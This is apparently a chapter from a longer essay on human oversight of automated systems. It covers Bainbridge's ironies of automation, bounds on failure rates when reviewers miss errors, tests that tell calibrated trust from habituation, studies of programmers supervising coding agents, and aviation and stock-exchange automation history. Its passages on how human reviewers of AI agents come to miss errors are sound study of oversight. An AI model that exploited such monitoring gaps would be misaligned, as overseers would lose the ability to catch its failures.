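Taking manual control requires practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and the process swings around its target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may have become a beginner again. This loss comes to light during a manual takeover, when the plant is probably behaving strangely and the operator needs more skill than usual. Operators also need a feel for the plant's current state.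 When they still ran plants by hand, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it.

Watching an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that hardly changes. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installs a computer because it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them. She can only judge whether they look acceptable, even though the company bought the computer because it thought human judgment was not good enough.

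The effect may also take years to appear. Many of the people supervising automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. If so, early success would be weak evidence that a rule requiring human review will keep working, because the rule could work well for a decade and then fail when those people retire, with no change to the rule or the system.

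In the main experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 programmers supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced a defect the automatic checks did not reveal. Beginners dealt with 17 per cent of these defects and advanced programmers with 57 per cent, though the groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These results fit Bainbridge's premise that a supervisor needs skill in the underlying task, but they do not show that supervising reduces that skill. Showing that would require studies that measure the loss directly.

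Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand briefly in each shift, or giving them a simulator. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. A company that automated to save money is unlikely to welcome that advice. Operators also didn't always accept a monitoring role. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night to keep operators from switching the process back to manual.

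### What a clean record proves

The natural argument for reviewing less is that nothing has gone wrong. The strength of that argument depends on how many failures the reviewers would have caught.

The calculation used earlier for the shuttle's 24 safe flights gives a general rule. If reviewers catch every failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on p, the chance that any one decision fails, is the value at which n clean decisions in a row would have a probability of 5 per cent:

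(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this formula to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. They credit it to Hanley. The formula works for n above about 30, and after 1,000 decisions without a failure it gives a bound of 0.3 per cent.

If reviewers catch only a share c of failures, each decision produces a *detected* failure with probability cp, and the bound on p becomes 3/(cn). Epidemiologists make the same kind of correction when they use a test that misses some infected animals to try to show that a herd is free of an infection.

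| Share of failures that reviewers detect | Upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 decisions with none detected |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% |
| 17% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 6% |

The two lower detection rates are illustrative but plausible. Human testers scored slightly below 17 per cent in the test that Anthropic cited for auto mode.

A bound of 6 per cent means that the record is consistent with a failure rate as high as 6 per cent, though the actual rate may be lower. At 6 per cent, 1,000 decisions would contain about 60 failures. Reviewers who detect 5 per cent of failures would catch three on average, and about one time in twenty they would catch none. For the same reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers who find no adverse effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them.

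As reviewers pay less attention, the record of failures that seems to justify paying less attention becomes less reliable. If they catch half as many failures while the system stays the same, the record will suggest that the system fails half as often. Managers may then cut review again. Volokh describes this type of slippery slope, in which people credit a policy with an improvement that had another cause. He notes that the policy's backers often play a leading part in evaluating it.

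A longer record may not help much if reviewers catch a smaller share of failures each year. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a year, and reviewers catch every failure in the first year, half in the second, a quarter in the third and so on. After ten years with no failures found, a manager who assumed perfect detection would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.03 per cent. But those ten years provide only as much evidence as about 2,000 fully checked decisions, so the correct bound is 0.15 per cent, and further years would barely lower it.

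The calculation is too pessimistic where failures are discovered in other ways. A lender that wrongly grants a loan will probably find out when the borrower stops paying, but it may never find out that it wrongly refused one. A clean record is least informative about errors that tend to go unnoticed, which are also the errors for which human review matters most.

### Telling calibrated trust from habituation

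Calibrated trust and habituation can both reduce checking, so the amount of review doesn't show which one is responsible. A better test needs an estimate of c, the share of errors reviewers catch, that doesn't depend on the failures they happened to catch. One way to get it is to plant known errors among real cases. If reviewers catch 34 of 200 planted errors, c is about 0.17.

A sensible reviewer of a very reliable system would look closely at few cases, so a low c doesn't prove habituation. An organisation can plant more errors, tell reviewers afterwards what they missed, and see whether they start to look harder, as calibrated reviewers should when errors become more common.

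In the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted their reliance to the quality of an adviser only when the researchers told them the right answers. When participants weren't told, an AI model that had been wrong on every earlier trial was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Reviewers who never learn how their decisions turned out are therefore unlikely to have learned from experience how much to trust a system. They could still have other good reasons to trust it, such as an outside audit.

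Effort per case also helps distinguish calibrated review from habituation. A calibrated reviewer spends less time on easy or trivial cases and more on difficult ones, whereas habituation should reduce effort on all of them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant, or that do not rise as the agent's work gets more complex. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although some of the difference may be time spent on repairs. Asking reviewers how confident they are is much less useful. In 34 of 43 misses, the programmers rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

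One result from the same experiment looks like habituation. Programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single correct result is very little evidence of reliability, so it hardly justifies such a drop. But the 11 tasks came from six people, and a larger study could easily find a smaller effect.

Planting errors can also cause problems. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate because the operator would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which operators performed worse with computer help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. These are reasons to plant few errors and to tell reviewers which ones were planted.

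Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. Ghanem proposes dividing a checker's miss rate on the system's own errors by the checker's miss rate on independently planted errors. A reviewer who misses 80 per cent of the system's errors and 40 per cent of the planted ones has a ratio of 2. Testing that reviewer with planted errors alone would put c at 0.6 when it is really 0.2. Ghanem adds that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check.

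### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and put it more strongly, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own goal, judge each of the agent's steps and follow output that arrives faster than they can read it. Routine approvals encourage quick, automatic judgments, and long use weakens the skills needed for careful ones. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success and train on them, tired users will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which will make later versions harder to oversee.

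Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as events unfold. They want organisations to rotate reviewers, have them regularly work unaided, and make them record their own decision before they see the agent's. These precautions are sensible, but the feedback loop is a hypothesis, and the slogan is stronger than some of the evidence behind it. Part of that evidence concerns AI use in general, such as writing essays with a chatbot, and part consists of developers' own accounts of boredom and inattention.

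The main reply is that less review is efficient when systems are reliable. Animal-health programmes have a formal version of this argument. In *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) add the cost of surveillance to the expected cost of the infections it misses. The best programme has the lowest total cost, which means accepting some missed infections. Several of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed reasoned similarly, checking closely when the stakes were high and letting minor work through. Light checking can also be more useful than it seems. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewing drafts with planted wrong figures caught a third of the errors with one lookup and all of them with nine. The model also checked more when it was told a higher error rate,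 but human reviewers seldom know the true rate.

The reply is right in principle, but a clean record is not enough to support it. Suppose a careful review costs £5 and catches every failure, and each failure costs £1,000. Careful review pays for itself if the failure rate is above 0.5 per cent. After 1,000 clean decisions under careful review, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3 per cent, and the company can reasonably stop checking every case. If its reviewers were catching only 17 per cent of failures, the bound is 1.8 per cent, and careful review might still save up to £18 a case. The existing review saves at most about £3 a case whatever share of failures, c, it catches, because c cancels out of the calculation. A clean record is good evidence that the current review achieves little, but it can't show whether this is because the system rarely fails or because the review misses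 the failures.

A system's accuracy alone does not determine how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76 per cent, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's.

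## The historical record: autopilots and airline crews

Airlines have handed parts of flying to machines since the 1930s. Pilots fought some of these changes in front of regulators, arbitrators and boards appointed by US presidents, so there is a public record of who objected, why, and what ended the objections.

### From the gyroscope to the automatic landing

*Controlling Aircraft* (2024) recounts how Lawrence Sperry, aged 21, demonstrated the first autopilot to a crowd in Paris on 18 June 1914. He held his hands in the air while the device controlled his flying boat. It used gyroscopes, spinning wheels that hold their direction when the aircraft tilts, as a steady reference for its corrections. The aviation history site Historic Wings (2012) describes the American response as muted outside the Navy.

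Some airlines objected to the weight. According to the New Zealand Herald's *Automatic Air Pilot* (1931), the device weighed 65 to 75 pounds, so a plane had to carry one passenger fewer. The operators of a new service between New York and Florida accepted that because they expected more safety and less strain on their pilots. In October 1931, Eastern Air Transport flew 18 journalists and other guests over Newark while the pilot sat with his hands clasped behind his head. Time's *Aeronautics* called this the first commercial installation. The airline had arranged the flight partly to placate the Department of Commerce, because a reporter had revealed its plans before it had applied for permission. The pilot still had to take off and land. About a year and a half later, Time's *Practiced Robot* complained that the machine jerked the aircraft about and strained the controls. Time's *Transport*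 later described it as standard on most airliners. None of these objections was based on a principle that a human must hold the controls in level flight.

Pride was more of an obstacle with flight instruments. *The Man in the Machine* (Schultz and Clark, 2020) discusses pilots who thought instruments were a crutch for less talented colleagues. In 1926 an army doctor, David Myers, and a pilot, William Ocker, worked with a spinning chair that disorients anyone who sits in it blindfolded. They realised that pilots who lost control in cloud were having a normal physical reaction rather than showing a lack of skill. The resistance took a few years to disappear. Pilots' trust in the instruments was about as clearly justified as any in the history of flying, because they had a good explanation of why their own senses failed and the instruments did not.

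Automatic landing took much longer to arrive. In 1937 Captain George Holloman of the US Army took off, let go of the controls, and did not touch them again until the aircraft had landed. The Army did not pursue fully automatic landings after that, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The First Autolanding*, and airline passengers experienced nothing similar for another 28 years.

In October 1962, the international federation of airline pilots' associations (IFALPA) brought more than 200 people from sixteen countries to Amsterdam to discuss all-weather landing. *All Weather Landing* (1962), a trade journal's account of the meeting, called the proper place of the pilot probably the most contentious question in the field and reported that the pilots present did not broadly agree about it. Two months earlier, Majendie, an engineer at Smiths, the British company that made the equipment, had tried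 to reassure pilots. His *Automatic Landing* (1963) argued that the system would change neither the size of the crew nor the basic responsibilities of an airline pilot.

The system entered service before the pilots had settled the question. On 3 June 1965, Britain's Air Registration Board approved it for the flare, when the aircraft raises its nose just before touchdown. A week later, a British European Airways Trident carrying 80 passengers used it for the flare while landing at Heathrow, according to *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965). The FAST Museum dates the first truly blind landing in passenger service to 4 November 1966.

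Majendie was right about responsibility. US regulations still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight and give that pilot final authority over its operation. Crews did shrink, but automatic landing was not the main reason.

### The dispute over the third crew member

In 1958, a DC-7 of the British airline BOAC had six people on the flight deck: a captain, two first officers, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. In *Flight deck changes over 50 years*, Frow remembers pilots taking over the radio and then the navigation. Little writes for History.com that airlines saved a lot of money by removing the jobs of radio operator, navigator and flight engineer.

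The flight engineer looked after the engines, fuel and other systems. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) traces the job's legal protection in the United States to 1948. After a series of accidents, the authorities required a flight engineer on every airliner certified for a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds. Most manufacturers and the airlines' association had opposed the idea. In 1965 the FAA dropped the weight limit for newly certified aircraft and asked instead whether the proposed crew could handle the workload. That year it certified the DC-9 for two pilots.

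After this public repeal, the argument moved into labour contracts, and for most of a decade the crew size of the Boeing 737 varied by airline. The FAA certified the aircraft for a crew of two in 1967, but the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) wanted three. In 1970, federal arbitrators gave United Air Lines' pilots a third crew member for the length of their next contract, after finding that an extra person would add to safety while the aircraft was new. Three other airlines followed. In 1971 an arbitrator let Aloha Airlines fly with two because it operated in light traffic and fair weather. Frontier's pilots gave up the third seat in their 1976 contract. Wien Air Alaska's pilots went on strike in May 1977 when the company cut the crew to two, and Congress eventually ordered the president to appoint a board to investigate, according to the board's *PEB 189 Report*. The two sides accepted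 a crew of two in 1979.

The next dispute was over the DC-9-80, a more automated DC-9 that the FAA certified for two pilots in August 1980. President Reagan appointed a three-member task force in March 1981, after an agreement with ALPA that averted a walkout, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. ALPA argued that two pilots could be overloaded in situations that were hard to predict but common, and that a third pair of eyes helped to avoid collisions. It also said that automated systems were less reliable than manufacturers claimed and often added to the workload. Its best technical point was that Douglas, the manufacturer, had compared workloads largely by counting the observable tasks that pilots performed. Douglas conceded that this left out mental work, which matters when a pilot is watching an autopilot and performing few observable tasks.

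The task force concluded in July 1981 that two pilots were enough for the DC-9-80 and potentially for the Boeing 757, Boeing 767 and Airbus A310, which were still in development. It had analysed 230 accidents involving US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. In 74 of them, official investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Crews of two | Crews of three |
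|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and most of it came from turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s. Crews of two did worse in the last row, mainly because their flights were shorter. The rates imply that those flights averaged about 55 minutes, compared with 1 hour 48 minutes for crews of three. Most accidents happen near airports, so McLucas and colleagues preferred the rates per departure.

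The task force called the two safety records statistically indistinguishable and judged crews of two "at least as safe". The second claim is stronger than the accident data support. The published rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents for crews of two and 51 for crews of three. With so few accidents, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the crews-of-two rate per departure runs from about half to about 1.4 times the rate for crews of three. The other evidence was mixed. Crews of two appeared more likely to report straying from their assigned altitude. When crews of three reported a near-collision that they had noticed in time to avoid, the third member had seen the other aircraft first in 37 per cent of cases. But crews of three also reported more near-collisions per departure. All of these reports were voluntary, and the task force gave them little weight.

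Certification also relied on a moving baseline. The task force noted that the only generally accepted way to evaluate workload was to compare a new aircraft with earlier designs. Douglas compared the DC-9-80 with the DC-9-50, and Boeing planned to compare the 757 and 767 with the 737. This was sensible because the older aircraft had safety records and the new ones had none, but it could not measure the cumulative change across successive designs. The task force described the DC-9-80's flight guidance system as another step in an evolution, with no fundamental change in the pilot's role, yet it expected such steps to alter that role significantly over the next 20 years.

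The task force also found that pilots used to crews of three tended to doubt that crews of two were as safe, while pilots used to crews of two tended to think they were just as safe. This is the most direct sign in the dispute that familiarity shaped opinion. The finding came from conversations, and the report gives no numbers. Pilots who flew in crews of two had seen that it worked, so their confidence may have been partly justified.

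ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* later claimed that the union accepted two-person crews only after rigorous tests had proved them safe. It also says Boeing required three-person crews on the first 737s, whereas the task force's chronology says the FAA certified the aircraft for two. ALPA had acknowledged in 1981 that a third crew member might one day be unnecessary, so its change of mind was not simply a surrender. But its account omits the strike and the ruling against the union, which did at least as much as the tests to end the dispute.

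Manufacturers made most of the change by designing new aircraft without the flight engineer's seat. In 1982 Airbus introduced a version of the A300 that automated the engineer's tasks. FlightGlobal lists it as the first wide-body airliner with a crew of two. Frow says the flight engineer's job effectively ended around 2002, when airlines grounded their three-crew 747s because of cost.

### Limits on the pilot's commands

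The Airbus A320 introduced a different kind of delegation in 1988. Its pilots use a small sidestick that sends electrical signals to computers, and the computers move the control surfaces. In normal operation, as Schultz explains, the software prevents a pilot from stalling the aircraft, flying it too fast or overstressing it. The captain is still the final legal authority, but the aircraft will not carry out some commands. This arrangement fits none of the five stages of delegation set out earlier, because the person acts and the machine can block the action.

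Some pilots worried that they would need to exceed those limits in an extreme situation. The reply was that the limits also gave pilots freedom, because they could pull the stick fully back to avoid a hillside without fear of stalling. On 26 June 1988 a newly delivered A320 crashed at an air show at Habsheim, in eastern France, where the crew had planned a slow pass at 100 feet. Code7700's *Case Study* reports that three of the 130 passengers died. The crash added to public doubts about computerised flying, although an air show stunt is a poor test of how a design performs in airline service.

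Nobody ruled on this dispute the way the task force had ruled on crew size. Airbus kept its limits, Boeing kept the traditional control wheel and designed its aircraft to leave more to the pilot, and airlines bought both. The objection seems to have faded as experience accumulated. Either habituation or justified trust could explain this.

### Air France 447 and the practice of manual flying

In June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic when its speed sensors iced over and the autopilot disconnected. The Airbus A330 was still flyable, but the crew stalled it and it crashed into the sea, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots had complete formal authority over the aircraft but lacked the skill to use it in that situation. The crash closely resembles the takeover problem that Bainbridge described in 1983. But a single accident cannot show whether the pilots had lost a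 skill through disuse or had never properly acquired it, and these two causes call for different remedies.

In 2013 the FAA advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allow, much as Bainbridge had recommended for plant operators. The advice shows that a regulator can notice a loss of effective authority and try to reverse it without changing the formal rules. However, airlines could ignore the advice without breaking any rule.

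### From two pilots to one

Large airliners have continued to require at least two pilots throughout this period. The most developed proposal would leave one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this "extended minimum-crew operations" and made it conditional on being at least as safe as current operations. A more ambitious version would have a single pilot for the whole flight. The agency's reasons for studying the idea included possible gains in safety and efficiency, and the needs of the industry.

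Rutten, Zon and Roelen assessed both versions for the agency in *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025) and found that, with current cockpits, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" (AIN, *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research*, 2025). *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (AFM.aero, 2025) lists the main risks as a pilot's incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness, and the lack of a colleague to cross-check. Before it reconsiders, EASA wants cockpits that can manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and provide autonomous safety backups (AVweb, *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*). The agency had already moved its target date from 2027 to 2030 (Mexico Business News, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, 2025). It later said that flying with a single pilot throughout was not foreseeable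 within a decade.

The technology is further along than the rules. FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now* mentions an Airbus A350 that taxied, took off and landed by itself while its two pilots kept their hands close to the controls. Some small private aircraft now carry an emergency system that a passenger can start with a button if the pilot collapses. The system then chooses an airport and lands. It addresses incapacitation, the most obvious reason to have a second pilot, but on aircraft where there may be nobody else who can fly. An airliner already has a second pilot, so a system that replaced that person would have to meet a higher standard than one used only as a last resort.

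The 1981 task force did not require a third crew member, because nobody had shown that one made flying safer. In 2025, EASA kept the second pilot because there was no proof that flying would be as safe without one. The decisions differed partly because two-person crews had already made more than 19 million jet departures in the United States by 1981, while there is no comparable record for airliners with a single pilot. But the outcome also depended on which side had to prove its case, and in 2025 it was the side that wanted to remove the second pilot.

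Pilots' unions are campaigning to keep two pilots in the cockpit. IFALPA told the UN's civil aviation body that automation can add safety for two pilots but cannot make up for having only one. ALPA's *Maintain Pilot Staffing Levels* asks the US government to keep the existing minimum, and the slogan in ALPA's *Two Pilots on the Flight Deck Keep the Skies Safe* is "Safety Starts with Two". Forty-five years ago, ALPA argued that two pilots were too few for the new jets. The crew size it considers acceptable has clearly changed, though two-pilot crews have also built up decades of experience since then. Airbus told reporters that pilots would remain at the heart of operations. The European Cockpit Association, another pilots' group, warned that the motives for cutting crews had not gone away.

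### Did automation spread because it saved lives?

Accident rates are consistent with the most favourable explanation, that airlines automated because it made flying safer. Between 1971 and 1980, as jets with two-person crews became common, both the total and the crew-related accident rates fell sharply, although the rates of fatal accidents and destroyed aircraft stayed roughly level. In 1980 US airlines carried out more than four million passenger operations without a fatal accident, and two-person crews flew 42 per cent of scheduled departures. McLucas and colleagues warned that the spread of two-person crews and the fall in accident rates need not be connected. Flying has become much safer still since then, but the same caution applies, because airlines also adopted collision-warning equipment and trained crews to work better as teams.

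The safety explanation is very strong for instruments, because human senses fail in cloud for a known reason. It is plausible for the early autopilot, because some airlines gave up a paying passenger to carry one. It is weak for the removal of the flight engineer. The task force found no clear safety advantage either way, and a crew of two costs less, so cost probably decided the matter. Frow recalls several occasions when a flight engineer's intervention "saved the day".

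The order of events suggests that the formal rules changed through open decisions rather than unnoticed drift. Regulators approved automatic landing on a known date, repealed the weight rule in public, and certified each aircraft for a stated crew. The captain's daily work also changed, but without a formal decision. Frow describes pilots turning from highly skilled artisans into operators and monitors of automatic systems, and Schultz compares the modern pilot to "the corpse at a funeral", whose presence people expect although he does little. Pilots' legal responsibility stayed the same throughout. Dates and rules can't show whether their attention declined as well, which is a question for laboratory work on complacency.

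This history also can't show how much each cause contributed, because better machines, lower costs and growing familiarity arrived together. The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from the 1970s, when some airlines flew the 737 with two people in the cockpit and others with three. But arbitrators did not assign crew sizes at random. They let Aloha fly with two because it had light air traffic and good weather, which would have made its flights safer with either crew size.

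## The historical record: automated trading

Most of the people whose work machines took over on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) lost their jobs, whereas airline pilots stayed in the cockpit and kept their legal authority when machines took over much of the flying. The NYSE case is useful because the steps toward automation can be dated and economists measured how much of the trading still went through people on the floor.

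### What specialists and brokers decided

Beunza and Millo (2015), in *Blended Automation*, describe the floor they observed in 2003, when the exchange had more than 80 per cent of the market. Each stock was assigned to one specialist, a dealer at a fixed post. The specialist gathered the brokers' orders and chose the price at which supply and demand balanced, and a clerk typed it into a computer. The specialist also traded with his firm's money to smooth out price jumps, and the exchange's rules required him to keep the market "fair and orderly".

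Floor brokers carried clients' orders to the posts on foot. They decided when to approach a specialist and how much of a large order to reveal. One broker with a lot of stock to buy first mentioned it to the specialist, who replied that things were "a little heavy", a hint that many others were buying and that the broker might do better to come back later.

This discretion was easy to abuse because specialists saw orders before other traders did. In 2004, the seven specialist firms paid $247 million to settle claims that they had profited at their customers' expense, according to The New York Sun's *Floor Brokers Are Braced For Change*. Anyone who wanted to replace specialists with a computer could therefore argue that the computer would be fairer as well as faster.

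### Thirty years of steps

In 1975, a small investor's order could take from several minutes to an hour to reach the trading floor. Third Way's *The Need For Speed* quotes this estimate from a report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2007) gives dates for the main changes that followed.

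| Year | What the exchange automated | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Delivery of 100-share orders to the floor, through a system called DOT | Specialists executed every trade |
| By 1984 | Delivery of larger orders and orders with a price limit | Specialists executed every trade |
| 2000 | Execution of some orders of up to 1,099 shares | Specialists executed the rest |
| 2003 | Updates to the best quoted prices | Specialists still executed most trades |
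| 2006–07 | Execution of most orders, up to a million shares | Specialists ran the opening and closing auctions and took over when prices moved very fast |

Floor traders' share of the exchange's volume fell from 70 per cent in 1990–91 to 55 per cent in 1997, about 20 per cent in mid-2006 and less than 10 per cent a year later.

Electronic delivery also made it easier for firms to use computers to buy or sell a whole basket of stocks at once, a practice called program trading. Many people blamed program trading for the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by almost 23 per cent. Afterwards, the exchanges agreed to halt all trading after very large falls, an arrangement known as a circuit breaker. The NYSE also stopped firms from using its electronic system for one common type of program trade on days when the Dow had moved sharply. Firms could still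 send the same orders through brokers on the floor, so people did part of the job again for a few hours. The exchange dropped its limits on program trading in 2007, but the market-wide circuit breakers remained.

By then, people were executing trades partly in name only. Only about 11 per cent of volume was executing automatically, according to the SEC's order approving the last step in the table, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Order Approving Proposed Rule Change* (2006). People on the floor handled the rest. Louis Pastina, the executive in charge of the change, told The New York Sun that the specialists together made about 40 million keystrokes a day, or as many as three per second each. A single trade may take several keystrokes, but nobody typing at that speed can give each order much thought.

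### Who resisted, and what happened to them

The SEC's *Regulation NMS* (2005) gave exchanges the decisive push to automate. It required traders to respect the best price at any exchange, but only if a computer could execute the order immediately. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade-Through Rule Reform*, written when the SEC proposed the change, explained that traders could ignore a better price from a manual market such as the NYSE. According to Beunza and Millo, the NYSE would have to answer each order within a second, while a specialist could need 30 seconds to hold an auction.

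A divided SEC approved Regulation NMS in April 2005 despite opposition from Congress and the industry, according to the Cato Institute's *Thirty Years War*. The two dissenting commissioners argued that the central rule was anti-competitive, according to Investment Executive's *Regulation NMS is accepted by the SEC*.

The NYSE responded with the Hybrid Market, which it introduced in phases. In the first two phases, most trading would still take place in the floor auction. The SEC received 43 letters about the plan. A group of independent brokers feared that the exchange would eventually abolish the auction, and that investors who relied on face-to-face bargaining would then get worse prices. Other commenters, including the mutual fund industry's association, complained that the plan did not automate enough.

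Floor brokers disagreed about the plan. Rodolfo Mass, who had worked on the floor for almost three decades, told The New York Sun that "sometimes speed kills" and predicted that fewer people would work there in two years. Andrew Frankel, who helped run another brokerage, was "very bullish". In March 2006, traders on the floor booed at the close of trading to protest against the chief executive, John Thain. By the end of that year, Thain had bought out the members who owned the exchange, which left the specialists with little power to stop the plan.

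The plan persuaded some brokers, such as Frankel, but most of its opponents lost to the regulator and the exchange's management, and many then lost their jobs. Mass was right about the floor, which was much emptier when Beunza and Millo returned in February 2008. Three of its five trading rooms eventually closed. The exchange also lost market share despite automating, falling from 83 per cent in 2003 to 27 per cent in 2009. Its computers took 360 milliseconds to process an order, compared with about ten for its rivals' computers.

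The critics also had a point about prices. Hendershott and Moulton compared 500 NYSE stocks with 500 similar ones on Nasdaq, a rival market, as the NYSE moved its stocks to the Hybrid Market between October 2006 and January 2007. Trading costs and short-lived price swings increased as floor trading declined. A later version of the study, *Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (2011), found that the time to execute an order at the market price fell from 10 seconds to less than one. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity* found that the automatic quotes introduced in 2003 had made large companies' shares cheaper to trade. Justified trust is therefore a reasonable explanation for accepting the 2003 change, but a weaker one for accepting the Hybrid Market, which made trading faster but more expensive.

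In November 2008, the exchange replaced the Hybrid Market with a system its floor traders had helped design. Specialists became "designated market makers", gave up their early view of incoming orders and traded through algorithms for most of the day. They still ran auctions by hand at the open, at the close and when a price moved too fast.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2.32 pm on 6 May 2010, with the market already unsettled by worries about Greek government debt, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. According to the official report, summarised in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the company had set a program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier large sale, the company had traded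 partly by hand and used programs that also took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade in fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon began reselling them. Their trading increased the volume, so the program sold faster. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely among themselves, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. By then, the E-mini had lost more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. One second later, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically paused trading for five seconds. The price then steadied and began to recover.

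Trading in individual shares was still disrupted. Many dealers' systems had also paused automatically, and staff had to decide whether it was safe to restart them. Some decided it was not. With few buyers left, some orders were filled at placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, at prices as low as one cent or as high as $100,000 a share. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 pm. The exchanges later agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades.

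*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by selling ahead of slower traders as buyers disappeared.

None of the cancelled trades came from the NYSE's floor. The exchange's system switches stocks to manual trading when their prices move too far, and it did so more than 70,000 times that day, compared with about 50 on a normal day. Shares in Procter & Gamble fell to $39 elsewhere but only to $56 at the NYSE. Beunza and Millo credit the people on the floor, who could tell that no economic news justified such prices. But staff cannot have considered 70,000 cases carefully in one day, and the delay may have helped as much as their judgment. The five-second pause in Chicago also worked, though it gave people hardly any time to think. The NYSE's slowdown may have hurt other exchanges, because traders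 could bypass its manual quotes and send their orders to markets with fewer buyers.

The 2008 design at least kept people in practice, as Bainbridge advised, by having them run auctions every day. Beunza and Millo doubted whether this would be enough to train the next generation.

### Circuit breakers, pre-trade limits and Knight Capital

After the flash crash, regulators kept automated trading and added automatic pauses. If a share's price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, trading in it would stop across the country for five minutes. The SEC approved these pauses for companies in the S&P 500 in June 2010 and for a wider group in September. In November, it adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls that check orders before they reach an exchange and block any that look erroneous or would take the firm past a preset financial limit. Each broker's chief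 executive must certify every year that its controls comply.

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, broke that rule at great cost on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how. Knight used a program to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. The program still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, engineers moved the counter that this function used to determine when an order was complete, without retesting the function.

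In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the program's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them, and nobody checked. The new code reused the signal that had once activated the old function. When the market opened at 9.30 am on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders and kept going because it had no working counter. To fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, which took it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

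People had several chances to intervene. From about 8 am, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old function, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them, so this may not have been habituation. After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position growing on a monitoring screen. The screen raised no alarms, did not display the firm's limits and could not stop an order. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those as well. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

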